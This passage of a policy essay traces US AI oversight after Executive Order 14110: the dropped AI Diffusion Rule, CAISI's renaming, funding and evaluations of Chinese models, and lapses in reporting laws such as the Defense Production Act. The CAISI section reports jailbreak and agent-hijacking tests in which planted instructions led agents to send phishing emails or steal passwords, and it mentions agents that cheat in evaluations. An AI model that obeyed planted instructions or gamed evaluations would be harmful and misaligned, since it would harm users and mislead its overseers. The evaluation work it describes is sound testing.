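The new administration might not have bothered with a repeal anyway, judging by its handling of another Biden rule on AI. BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025. It extended licensing of advanced AI chips to exports worldwide and added controls on the weights of some models. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that it was an interim final rule, which an agency makes binding before it considers comments. According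 to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*, the rule took effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to meet the main requirements until 15 May.

In April, seven Republican senators urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. On 13 May, two days before the main requirements took effect, BIS announced that it would drop the rule. It promised to publish a formal notice of repeal and to issue a simpler replacement later. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status," as Kharon reported.

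Law firms described the status of the AI Diffusion Rule differently. Thompson Hine wrote that Commerce "was rescinding" the rule, while Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) said it had "initiated a rescission." Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) referred only to an "intent to rescind," and this cautious wording proved the most accurate. Congress has exempted export control rules from the usual comment procedure, so BIS could have repealed the rule with a single notice, but more than a year later BTW Media found that formal repeal was still only planned.

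BIS sent a replacement for the Diffusion Rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that the official posting gave no reason, and that an American official later said the rule "was always a draft." The government's regulatory plan, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), had promised to rescind only "portions" of the Diffusion Rule. The rule remained in the regulations, but nobody applied its new requirements. Exporters still had to follow the older chip controls, which BIS continued to enforce.

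Under BIS's draft rule, companies would have given details of security and testing only in answer to questions from BIS, and the draft set no deadline for BIS to send those questions. An administration could have ended most of the reporting without announcing anything, simply by never sending them.

Finishing the rule would still have had some value, unless Congress canceled it. Cautious companies might have kept sending the notices, and a later administration could have resumed enforcement without writing a new rule. But the rule would probably have done more to keep the legal duty in place than to keep information coming in.

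### How long executive orders last

Executive Order 14110 lasted 448 days, which is unusually short. In a Hoover Institution interview with the political scientist Sharece Thrower, Herhalt summarized Thrower's research as showing that an average of five years pass before a president first amends or supersedes an order, and up to 13 before one revokes it completely.

The main study, *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017, *American Journal of Political Science*), covers revocations between 1937 and 2013. It uses survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate how various factors change the risk that a president revokes an order in a given year, if it has lasted until then. These include factors fixed at signing, such as whether the other party controlled part of Congress, and factors that change over time, such as how far the current president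 disagrees with the one who signed the order.

Thrower found that orders issued during conflict between Congress and the president last longer, and in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* attributes this to higher quality and broader agreement. Student notes on Knowt, *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, put the risk of revocation 20% lower for orders issued under divided government and 30% lower for orders with recent statutory authority. These second-hand figures deserve some caution. Biden signed the AI order while Republicans controlled the House, which by this reasoning should have helped it. But he did not need their agreement, and some of them later attacked the order as illegal.

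The precise estimates are fragile. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky 2024) corrected errors in Thrower's data and extended them to January 2021, for a total of nearly 6,500 orders. The corrected results were broadly similar to the originals, but the paper's supplement shows that adding or removing control variables can make the effects of divided government and some other factors positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The results for disagreement between the two presidents were the most robust. That fits the AI order, which a president of the other party revoked on his first day in office, after promising a different policy.

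Lowande and Poznansky also found that presidents had never revoked 74% of the orders in their main analysis. That figure doesn't show how many orders still have an effect, because an order can remain legally in force long after it stops doing anything. Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 such orders at once in 1986, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original data, and his White House described them as "obsolete or inactive." Revoking so many old orders together probably also raises the average age at revocation, which makes 13 years a poor guide to how long a controversial new order will last.

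Lowande and Poznansky argue that orders last longer when a successor cannot easily reverse their results, as with selling land, building a base or releasing secret documents. Presidents revoked 21% of these orders, compared with 30% of others. A change of party mainly raised the risk of revocation for orders that needed continuing enforcement. The AI reporting duty clearly belonged to that group, because BIS had to keep asking for new information. Trump could stop officials from receiving more survey answers, although they would still know what was in the ones they had already read.

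Recent presidents may also revoke their predecessors' orders faster than the older data suggest. According to *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on the same subject, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017. Trump revoked 78 items on his first day in 2025. That count includes memoranda, so the comparison is not exact, but the increase is large.

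*Persistent unilateral action* argues that an order can also last if it strengthens a group that will later defend it. The reporting duty was unlikely to create such a group. The companies did the paperwork, and the reports were confidential, so researchers, journalists and the public had never received anything they would miss.

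## The AI Safety Institute and its change into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Trump's revocation ended the reporting duty but did not close the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up two days after Biden's order to test AI models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and narrowed its mission. CAISI has since signed testing agreements with three more developers. It has also lost two directors within three months, and in 2026 White House officials told it to stop publishing its reports.

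### An office without a statute of its own

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the institute on 1 November 2023. According to its announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), NIST would run the institute to support the work the order had assigned to the department. The institute would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study new risks.

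The Commerce Department set up the institute at Biden's direction, using powers that NIST already had. Some accounts, including one by the trade site MeriTalk, say Executive Order 14110 created the institute, but the order never mentions it. NIST has long researched measurement and helped industry write voluntary standards, and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directed it to do the same for AI. When Trump revoked the order, the institute lost much of its original purpose but kept its legal basis.

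No law required NIST to keep the institute or specified what it had to do. Congress gave it only up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a company blog post, gives the same figure for 2024 and 2025. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). NIST also formed a consortium of companies, universities and other groups, which had about 280 members by late 2024.

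### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls them the first of their kind between the government and industry. According to ANSI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release and would work with the companies on how to evaluate and reduce risks.

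Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. A company could therefore hold back a model, or hand it over too late for much testing, without breaking any law. The institute could decline to test a model, but it could not delay a release, whatever it found.

The agreements let government staff run their own tests on models, while the reporting duty covered only tests that developers had chosen to run. But the agreements covered finished or nearly finished models, and BIS would not have learned from them where the large clusters were or what companies planned to train next.

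The U.S. Department of Commerce reported that by the end of October the institute had finished testing one new advanced model before its release. The institute and its British counterpart published test results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December. Biden had meanwhile signed a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main contact for developers on voluntary testing.

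### From safety to standards and innovation

The institute's future was in doubt during the first months of Trump's term. The review of Biden's AI policies that Trump ordered on 23 January covered most of its work. Kelly left in February, the same month that news outlets reported NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with little job protection. The institute was just over a year old, so it was more exposed to such cuts than NIST's older laboratories. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes "significant changes" in this period and an expectation that the office would turn from AI safety to speeding up AI.

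Lutnick settled the question of closure on 3 June 2025, when he announced the institute's new name in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said innovators would no longer be limited by these standards. This was an odd description of the institute, which had never regulated anyone and whose agreements and guidelines were voluntary.

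The table compares the new mission with the old one. Its description of the old mission is based on the founding announcement and two summaries, Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) and ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

| Subject | Institute, 2023–24 | Center, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
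| Standards | Safety, security and testing of models | Security of AI systems, and help for industry with voluntary standards |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not mentioned |
| Discrimination and privacy | Reducing algorithmic discrimination; AI that preserves privacy | Not mentioned |
| Developers | Evaluating the most advanced models, from 2024 under voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations, as industry's "primary point of contact" |
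| Foreign models | Not mentioned | Comparing them with American ones, tracking their adoption, and looking for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Partners at home | Universities, industry, government, civil society | Developers and evaluators; defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Work abroad | Aligning work with similar institutes in allied countries | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; US dominance of AI standards |

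The office's stated mission no longer included individual rights, discrimination or the labeling of AI content. Public safety was no longer a separate heading, and the word "safety" appears in Lutnick's statement only as part of the old name. The office's international role was nearly reversed. It had sought common ground with foreign governments and was now supposed to protect American companies from their rules.

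The center continued to test for the most serious misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, two of the dangers that section 4.2 of the 2023 order singled out. It also remained industry's contact point, since Lutnick's description of that role closely follows Biden's 2024 memorandum. It is less clear whether the center still covers risks such as a model copying itself or escaping human control. The word "demonstrable" could exclude them as speculative, but "such as" allows for risks that are not listed, and the center has since published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

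NIST staff described rather different priorities in slides from March 2026. NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center: the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. Testing can serve several of these aims, but none of the five is to find out whether an American model is too dangerous to release.

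The name changed again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI. Hardly anything else changed this time. The mission on the office's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is Lutnick's 2025 text with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few other small edits.

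### Testing Chinese models

In July 2025 the White House told the center, in America's AI Action Plan, to study leading Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. The first came out on 30 September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

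In the security tests, evaluators used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The evaluators also tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email, by planting malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models, and some of them sent phishing emails or stole passwords in the simulation.

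Lutnick announced these findings with the words "American AI dominates," but the center has since reported results less favorable to American models, which makes it less likely that it produced these to order. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less to run than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, found that DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

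The 2026 evaluation also estimated how far behind the model was. Its method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each model *i* gets an ability score θ_i and each task *j* a difficulty score δ_j, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The center fitted these scores to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted them to a scale on which 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times as high. The center estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind, based on when American models had reached similar scores.

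DeepSeek's own published results suggested a lag of only about two months. The center had chosen its benchmarks before seeing any scores, and two of them were not public, so developers could not easily train their models to do well on them. On one of these, which measures how well a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public software benchmark, their scores were closer, at 74% and 81%. This difference is a good argument for government testing as well as reporting, because BIS's quarterly reports would have contained developers' own test results, which can make a model look better than it is even when they are accurate.

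In late 2025, the center also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found it the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind leading American ones. The model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when responding in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. Adoption was low, with a tenth as many downloads from the main model-sharing site in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its own first month.

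A fuller evaluation, of GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, followed in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when evaluators gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws and expressed no malicious intent.

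Anyone can download the weights of all these Chinese models. The center downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented servers without asking Z.ai for anything. It cannot do that with most leading American models. To measure their full abilities for comparison, it used non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with some safeguards switched off. The center can therefore study the foreign models it mainly evaluates without their developers' cooperation, but it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation to study the models that section 4.2 mostly concerned.

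### More agreements and fewer publications

Developers continued to cooperate. On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings, although the center's 2025 mission referred only to unclassified evaluations. The center later had a role in the administration's 2026 arrangements for testing models before release.

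The public saw little of this work. The reports with detailed scores were about Chinese models and used American ones mainly for comparison. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the center to pause its public reports while the White House implemented a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing *The Wall Street Journal*, links the instruction to fears that new models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those fears are a reasonable ground for withholding some results but a weaker one for withholding all of them, since the center could have left out the dangerous details.

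In a letter on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the center keep publishing where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised its work on DeepSeek for helping American businesses avoid unsafe models. The pause was not complete, since NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July. But members of Congress were asking about the missing reports in August, and a November Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still described the office as having stopped publishing its research.

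### Money, staff and leaders

The center had about $15 million to spend in fiscal year 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Congress provided $10 million, and the other $5 million was half of a federal technology fund loan spread over two years. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the whole budget would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

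IFP estimates that the center would need $26 million a year for a basic version of its tasks and $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the Action Plan. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. Britain spends about eight times the center's $10 million on its own AI testing body. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources," FedScoop (2026) reported. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had challenged Raimondo over the Defense Production Act in 2024, thought it needed close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Supporters of more funding included some opponents of the reporting duty.

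In 2026, leadership was a bigger problem for the center than money. In April, Commerce picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director, then replaced him after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a Commerce official who thanked Burns and described a change of direction. *The Washington Post*, as cited by MeriTalk, reported that the White House had Burns removed when it realized he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, and *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as the center's acting head. The center still had no permanent director in November.

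By then the White House was becoming more involved in running the office. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in the spring to help manage it, and in October the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by *The Information*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the center more attention and money.

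### Why the office outlived the duty

The institute survived Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 because it could continue under NIST's existing powers, even though it had been helping to carry out the order. Those powers don't explain why Lutnick kept it in June, when he could have closed it and reassigned its staff.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards. Carson said that the office's "core mission" continued under a new name because lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public wanted it to. His group had campaigned for the institute, so it had reason to present the outcome as a success. Still, later events support his claim of broad backing. Budd, Obernolte and Kratsios all spoke in favor of the center, and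 in June 2026 OpenAI called for strengthening it.

Its usefulness to national security probably helped the institute survive, but it can't have been decisive, because BIS defended the reporting rule on the same ground and the rule did not survive. A more telling difference is that companies could refuse to work with the institute. They got expert testing, some of it by people with access to classified knowledge about weapons, and risked no penalty if they stopped cooperating. Republicans who called the reporting duty an abuse of emergency powers had no similar complaint about a voluntary agreement. The duty was also part of an order that Trump had promised to cancel.

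In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) took a more pessimistic view of the renaming, calling it a pivot away from long-term risk and public accountability, toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all." He has turned out to be largely right about accountability, but the record on risk is better than he feared, because the office has tested unreleased models with their safeguards removed. However, only the office and its voluntary agreements survived, and nothing replaced the government's authority to require information from unwilling developers.

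### The attempts to write it into law

In April 2024 a group of senators from both parties, led by Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the institute a firmer footing by establishing it in statute. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July. In September the House science committee approved a similar bill from Obernolte, a Republican, which would have called the office the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. That name omitted the word "safety" nine months before Lutnick removed it from the institute's name.

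In October about 60 companies and other organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, urged Congress to pass a bill before the end of the year. The large AI companies had less to fear from the bill than from the reporting rule, because the bill would have kept their cooperation voluntary.

Neither chamber voted on its bill. The annual defense bill, which often carries smaller measures that don't get their own vote, passed in December without a provision for the institute. Lack of time was part of the reason, and the election probably was too. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and few Republicans would have wanted to make his institute permanent just before Trump could decide what to do with it. Both bills expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, 17 days before Trump took office.

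## Federal reporting laws that lapsed or went unenforced

Congress has passed laws requiring American companies to report their owners, their pollution and the prices they pay for cattle. Such laws are harder to undo than Executive Order 14110, but some have also lapsed or been weakened. In 2025 Congress let most of the Defense Production Act (DPA), the legal basis for the 2023 AI reporting requirement, expire for six weeks. The same year, the Treasury exempted more than 99% of the companies covered by an ownership reporting law, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed ending most greenhouse gas reporting. A 1986 law on toxic chemicals has held up better, although the EPA weakened it for about two years.

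### The moving expiry date of the Defense Production Act

The DPA has had a sunset clause since Congress passed it in 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) counts at least 53 renewals, about one every 17 months. Congress has also used the clause to shrink the act. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress renewed only three of the act's original seven titles in 1953. It let the powers to requisition property, fix prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control consumer credit expire.

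The last two long renewals lasted five and six years. Since the second of them ended, Congress has moved the date three times.

| Expiry date | What happened next |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Most of the act lapsed until 12 November |
| 30 January 2026 | Congress extended it in December 2025, in the annual defense bill |
| 30 September 2026 | Congress extended it in a stopgap funding law, which Trump signed on 2 September |
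| 11 December 2026 | The present expiry date |

The 2025 lapse began on the same day as a government shutdown, and a single law ended both. Trump signed it on 12 November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). The latest extension also came in a funding law, whose section on the DPA only replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" (Congressional Record, 2026).

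Few members of Congress seem to want the DPA to end. The Senate passed the September law 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), though they were voting on whether to keep the government open, and the DPA was one small item among dozens. Attaching the DPA to a funding bill is a convenient way to renew it, but it can lapse if Congress cannot agree on funding.

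Another stopgap funding law is the most likely way past the December deadline, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). The White House has reportedly suggested that it run until 31 March, while some Democrats prefer February. If it also extends the DPA, as the last stopgap did, the act will have had five expiry dates in about 18 months.

### Whether officials can ask questions during a lapse

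The sunset clause exempts a few sections of the DPA but not section 705, the information-gathering power, even though section 705's own terms extend it for two years after the act stops being in force. A company that wanted to ignore a survey during the 2025 lapse could have argued that the whole section had expired, including the two-year extension. The government could have replied that this reading would leave the extension with no effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a law pointless.

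The government's reading seems better, but even under that reading, officials may ask only for what they need to enforce or administer the act, and there is less to administer when most of it has expired. Section 705 also bans disclosing companies' answers, so if it had lapsed, companies would have had to rely on more general laws protecting trade secrets.

If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had finished its AI rule and the new administration had kept it, one of the quarterly notices would have been due on 15 October 2025, two weeks after the Defense Production Act lapsed. Cautious developers would have filed anyway, but a reluctant one would have had a plausible legal reason to wait. A developer with a large enough cluster could have started and finished a reportable training run before Congress renewed the act.

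The government still runs industrial surveys of this kind. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to identify barriers to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). Newsroom America lists the announcement under the Defense Production Act. So the January 2025 revocation ended the AI questions, while Congress's missed deadlines put the legal basis for all such surveys in doubt.

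### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer questions under the information-gathering power from $10,000 to $100,000, and would do the same for the maximum fine for an official who breaks confidentiality. The president could no longer use the power to obtain sensitive personal information, defined as information whose loss or disclosure could cause substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. That ban would hardly affect questions about chips and training runs, but it might matter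 if BIS asked for the names of employees with access to a model's weights.

A fine of $100,000 would still mean little to a frontier developer. The longer authorization term matters more, because an agency could plan several years of regular reports without worrying that its authority might expire during the next budget negotiations.

The bill would not settle whether the DPA allows AI reporting requirements. The Congressional Research Service describes no change to the "necessary or appropriate" test. The bill would let the government use the DPA to make companies put its orders first only during declared emergencies and disasters. Opponents of the 2023 reporting duty had complained that AI was not an emergency, but the bill would not put the same limit on gathering information.

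Two other provisions in the bill might help a future administration that wanted reports from AI developers, though neither would itself require any. One would add preparation for public health emergencies to the definition of national defense, which would strengthen the case for asking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The other would set up a subcommittee of officials to study how AI and other new technologies affect national defense.

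### Laws that lapse and return

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has the same deadline as the DPA. It protects companies from certain lawsuits and from disclosure under public records laws when they share data on cyberattacks with the government or each other, but it does not require them to report anything. Without the law, sharing remains legal but becomes riskier, and lawyers may advise companies to stop.

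Congress has let the federal cyber information-sharing law lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), first during the autumn 2025 shutdown and again after the January 2026 deadline. The Defense Production Act did not lapse at that deadline only because Congress had already put its extension into the defense bill. The September stopgap then moved the information-sharing law's expiry date to 11 December.

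The White House and industry have both called for a long renewal of CISA 2015 (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). In November a coalition of 35 industry groups pressed Congress for one (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). But in 2025 Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the committee responsible for the law, held up a long renewal. A sunset clause lets one well-placed opponent do this because the law expires unless Congress renews it.

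If the 2015 act expires, its protections continue for anything that companies shared beforehand. A company that shared data in September 2025 would therefore keep those protections even if the act lapsed in October. Section 705 of the DPA is much less clear about what its two extra years protect.

A lapse in a reporting law can suspend the duty to report for longer than the lapse itself. The September stopgap also extended the Livestock Mandatory Reporting Act of 1999, which makes large meatpackers report the prices they pay for animals so that the Department of Agriculture can publish them. Congress let that act lapse in September 2005 and renewed it in October 2006. The department then had to write its regulations again, and the new ones took effect only in July 2008. Reporting was therefore voluntary for nearly three years, though most packers continued. They and the farmers who sold to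 them used the published prices, which gave the packers a reason to keep reporting. An AI developer sending confidential reports to BIS would not have that reason.

### The Corporate Transparency Act

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous shell companies, as Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement* (2026) explains. The act requires companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. Beneficial owners are the people who control a company or own at least 25% of it. The duty is set by statute and has no expiry date, so in principle it was much more secure than the AI reporting duty.

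FinCEN expected about 32 million existing companies to report, with a deadline of 1 January 2025. Small businesses challenged the act in several courts, and in December 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked it nationwide. The Supreme Court lifted that order in January, and another Texas judge suspended a second such order in February. FinCEN set a new deadline of 21 March.

American companies never had to meet the new deadline for reporting under the Corporate Transparency Act. On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the reporting requirement against American citizens or companies, according to Legalesq's *March Update Corporate Transparency Act CTA* (2025). On the day of the new deadline, FinCEN issued an interim final rule that exempted them (Boardman Clark, *FinCEN Issues Final Rule Exempting U.S. Companies and Persons*, 2026). Only companies formed abroad and registered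 to do business in the United States still had to report, and they made up far less than 1% of the companies originally covered.

The Treasury relied on an exemption power in the act. Congress had exempted 23 kinds of company, such as banks and large firms with American offices, and allowed the Treasury Secretary to exempt any other "class of entities" if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agreed in writing. The Treasury Secretary must also find that reports from that class would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful for fighting crime or protecting national security. FinCEN treated nearly every company in the country as one class.

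In December 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the act as constitutional, but by then the companies that had challenged it no longer had to report.

FinCEN made the exemption permanent in a final rule in August 2026. It will delete the information Americans had already filed, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the rule would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security. Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting* describes a one-time deletion that FinCEN will coordinate with the National Archives.

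Deleting the owners' information goes further than anything known to have happened to the answers to the 2024 AI survey. A later administration could repeal the exemption, but it would have to collect the information again. Owners can reasonably object to the government keeping personal details it no longer has a right to demand, but officials could have addressed much of that objection by restricting access.

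On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in Oregon. They argue that FinCEN rewrote the act by exempting nearly every company Congress meant to include, and that the deletion would break federal record-keeping rules, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). The first argument looks strong, because Congress would hardly have carefully listed 23 exemptions if it had wanted the Treasury to exempt almost every other company. The Treasury can reply that the act does not limit the size of an exempted class and that the three officials made the decision Congress assigned to them.

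The law firm Butler Snow, in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026), warns that the rule may not permanently end the reporting duty for American companies. One advantage of a statute is that the states can ask a court to restore the duty because Congress never repealed it, whereas nobody could ask a court to restore Executive Order 14110. But the states sued 19 months after the first exemption, and American companies had no duty to report throughout that time.

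### The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has a weaker legal basis. In a December 2007 spending law, Congress gave EPA at least $3.5 million and 18 months to write a rule requiring companies to report greenhouse gas emissions "above appropriate thresholds in all sectors of the economy." EPA finished the rule in 2009. It covers about 8,000 facilities and suppliers, most of which report because they emit at least 25,000 metric tons a year. EPA publishes the figures.

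Congress told EPA to write the rule but did not say how long to keep it. Courts generally presume that an instruction in an annual spending law lasts only for that year unless the text shows otherwise. EPA based its continuing authority on section 114 of the Clean Air Act, which says the agency "may" require reports to carry out that act. Section 114 therefore resembles section 705 of the DPA in letting officials ask for information without obliging them to.

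In September 2025, EPA proposed ending reporting for 46 of the program's 47 source categories. It argued that section 114 does not require it to collect the data and that it does not need the data to meet its other legal obligations. It estimated that companies would save up to $2.4 billion over ten years, which comes to about $30,000 a year for each reporter.

The remaining category, oil and gas, shows that tying a report to another program protects it only while that program runs. In 2022 Congress created a charge on methane emissions from oil and gas companies and told EPA to base it on their reports. EPA would need the reports to calculate the charge, so it could not easily drop them as unnecessary. But in July 2025 Congress postponed the charge until 2034, and EPA then proposed to suspend most of the reporting until 2034 as well.

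Existing duties continue until a final repeal takes effect. Opponents of the repeal would have a stronger case in court than opponents of an AI repeal, since EPA has published the data for over a decade and others rely on it. Companies that store carbon dioxide underground, for example, use reports to the program to support their claims for a federal tax credit. But Congress told EPA only to start a program, so it is difficult to argue that EPA must keep it.

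### How the Toxics Release Inventory survived

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories in certain industries have to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land.

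Congress wrote the main terms into the act. It applies to facilities with at least ten full-time employees that make or process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. It sets an initial list of chemicals and a yearly reporting deadline of 1 July. It also requires EPA to publish the results in a public database and allows private citizens to sue companies that fail to report.

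EPA can change some of these terms. It may set a different threshold only if the new one still captures "a substantial majority of total releases" of the chemical. To make reports less frequent, it must notify Congress and then wait at least a year before starting to write the rule.

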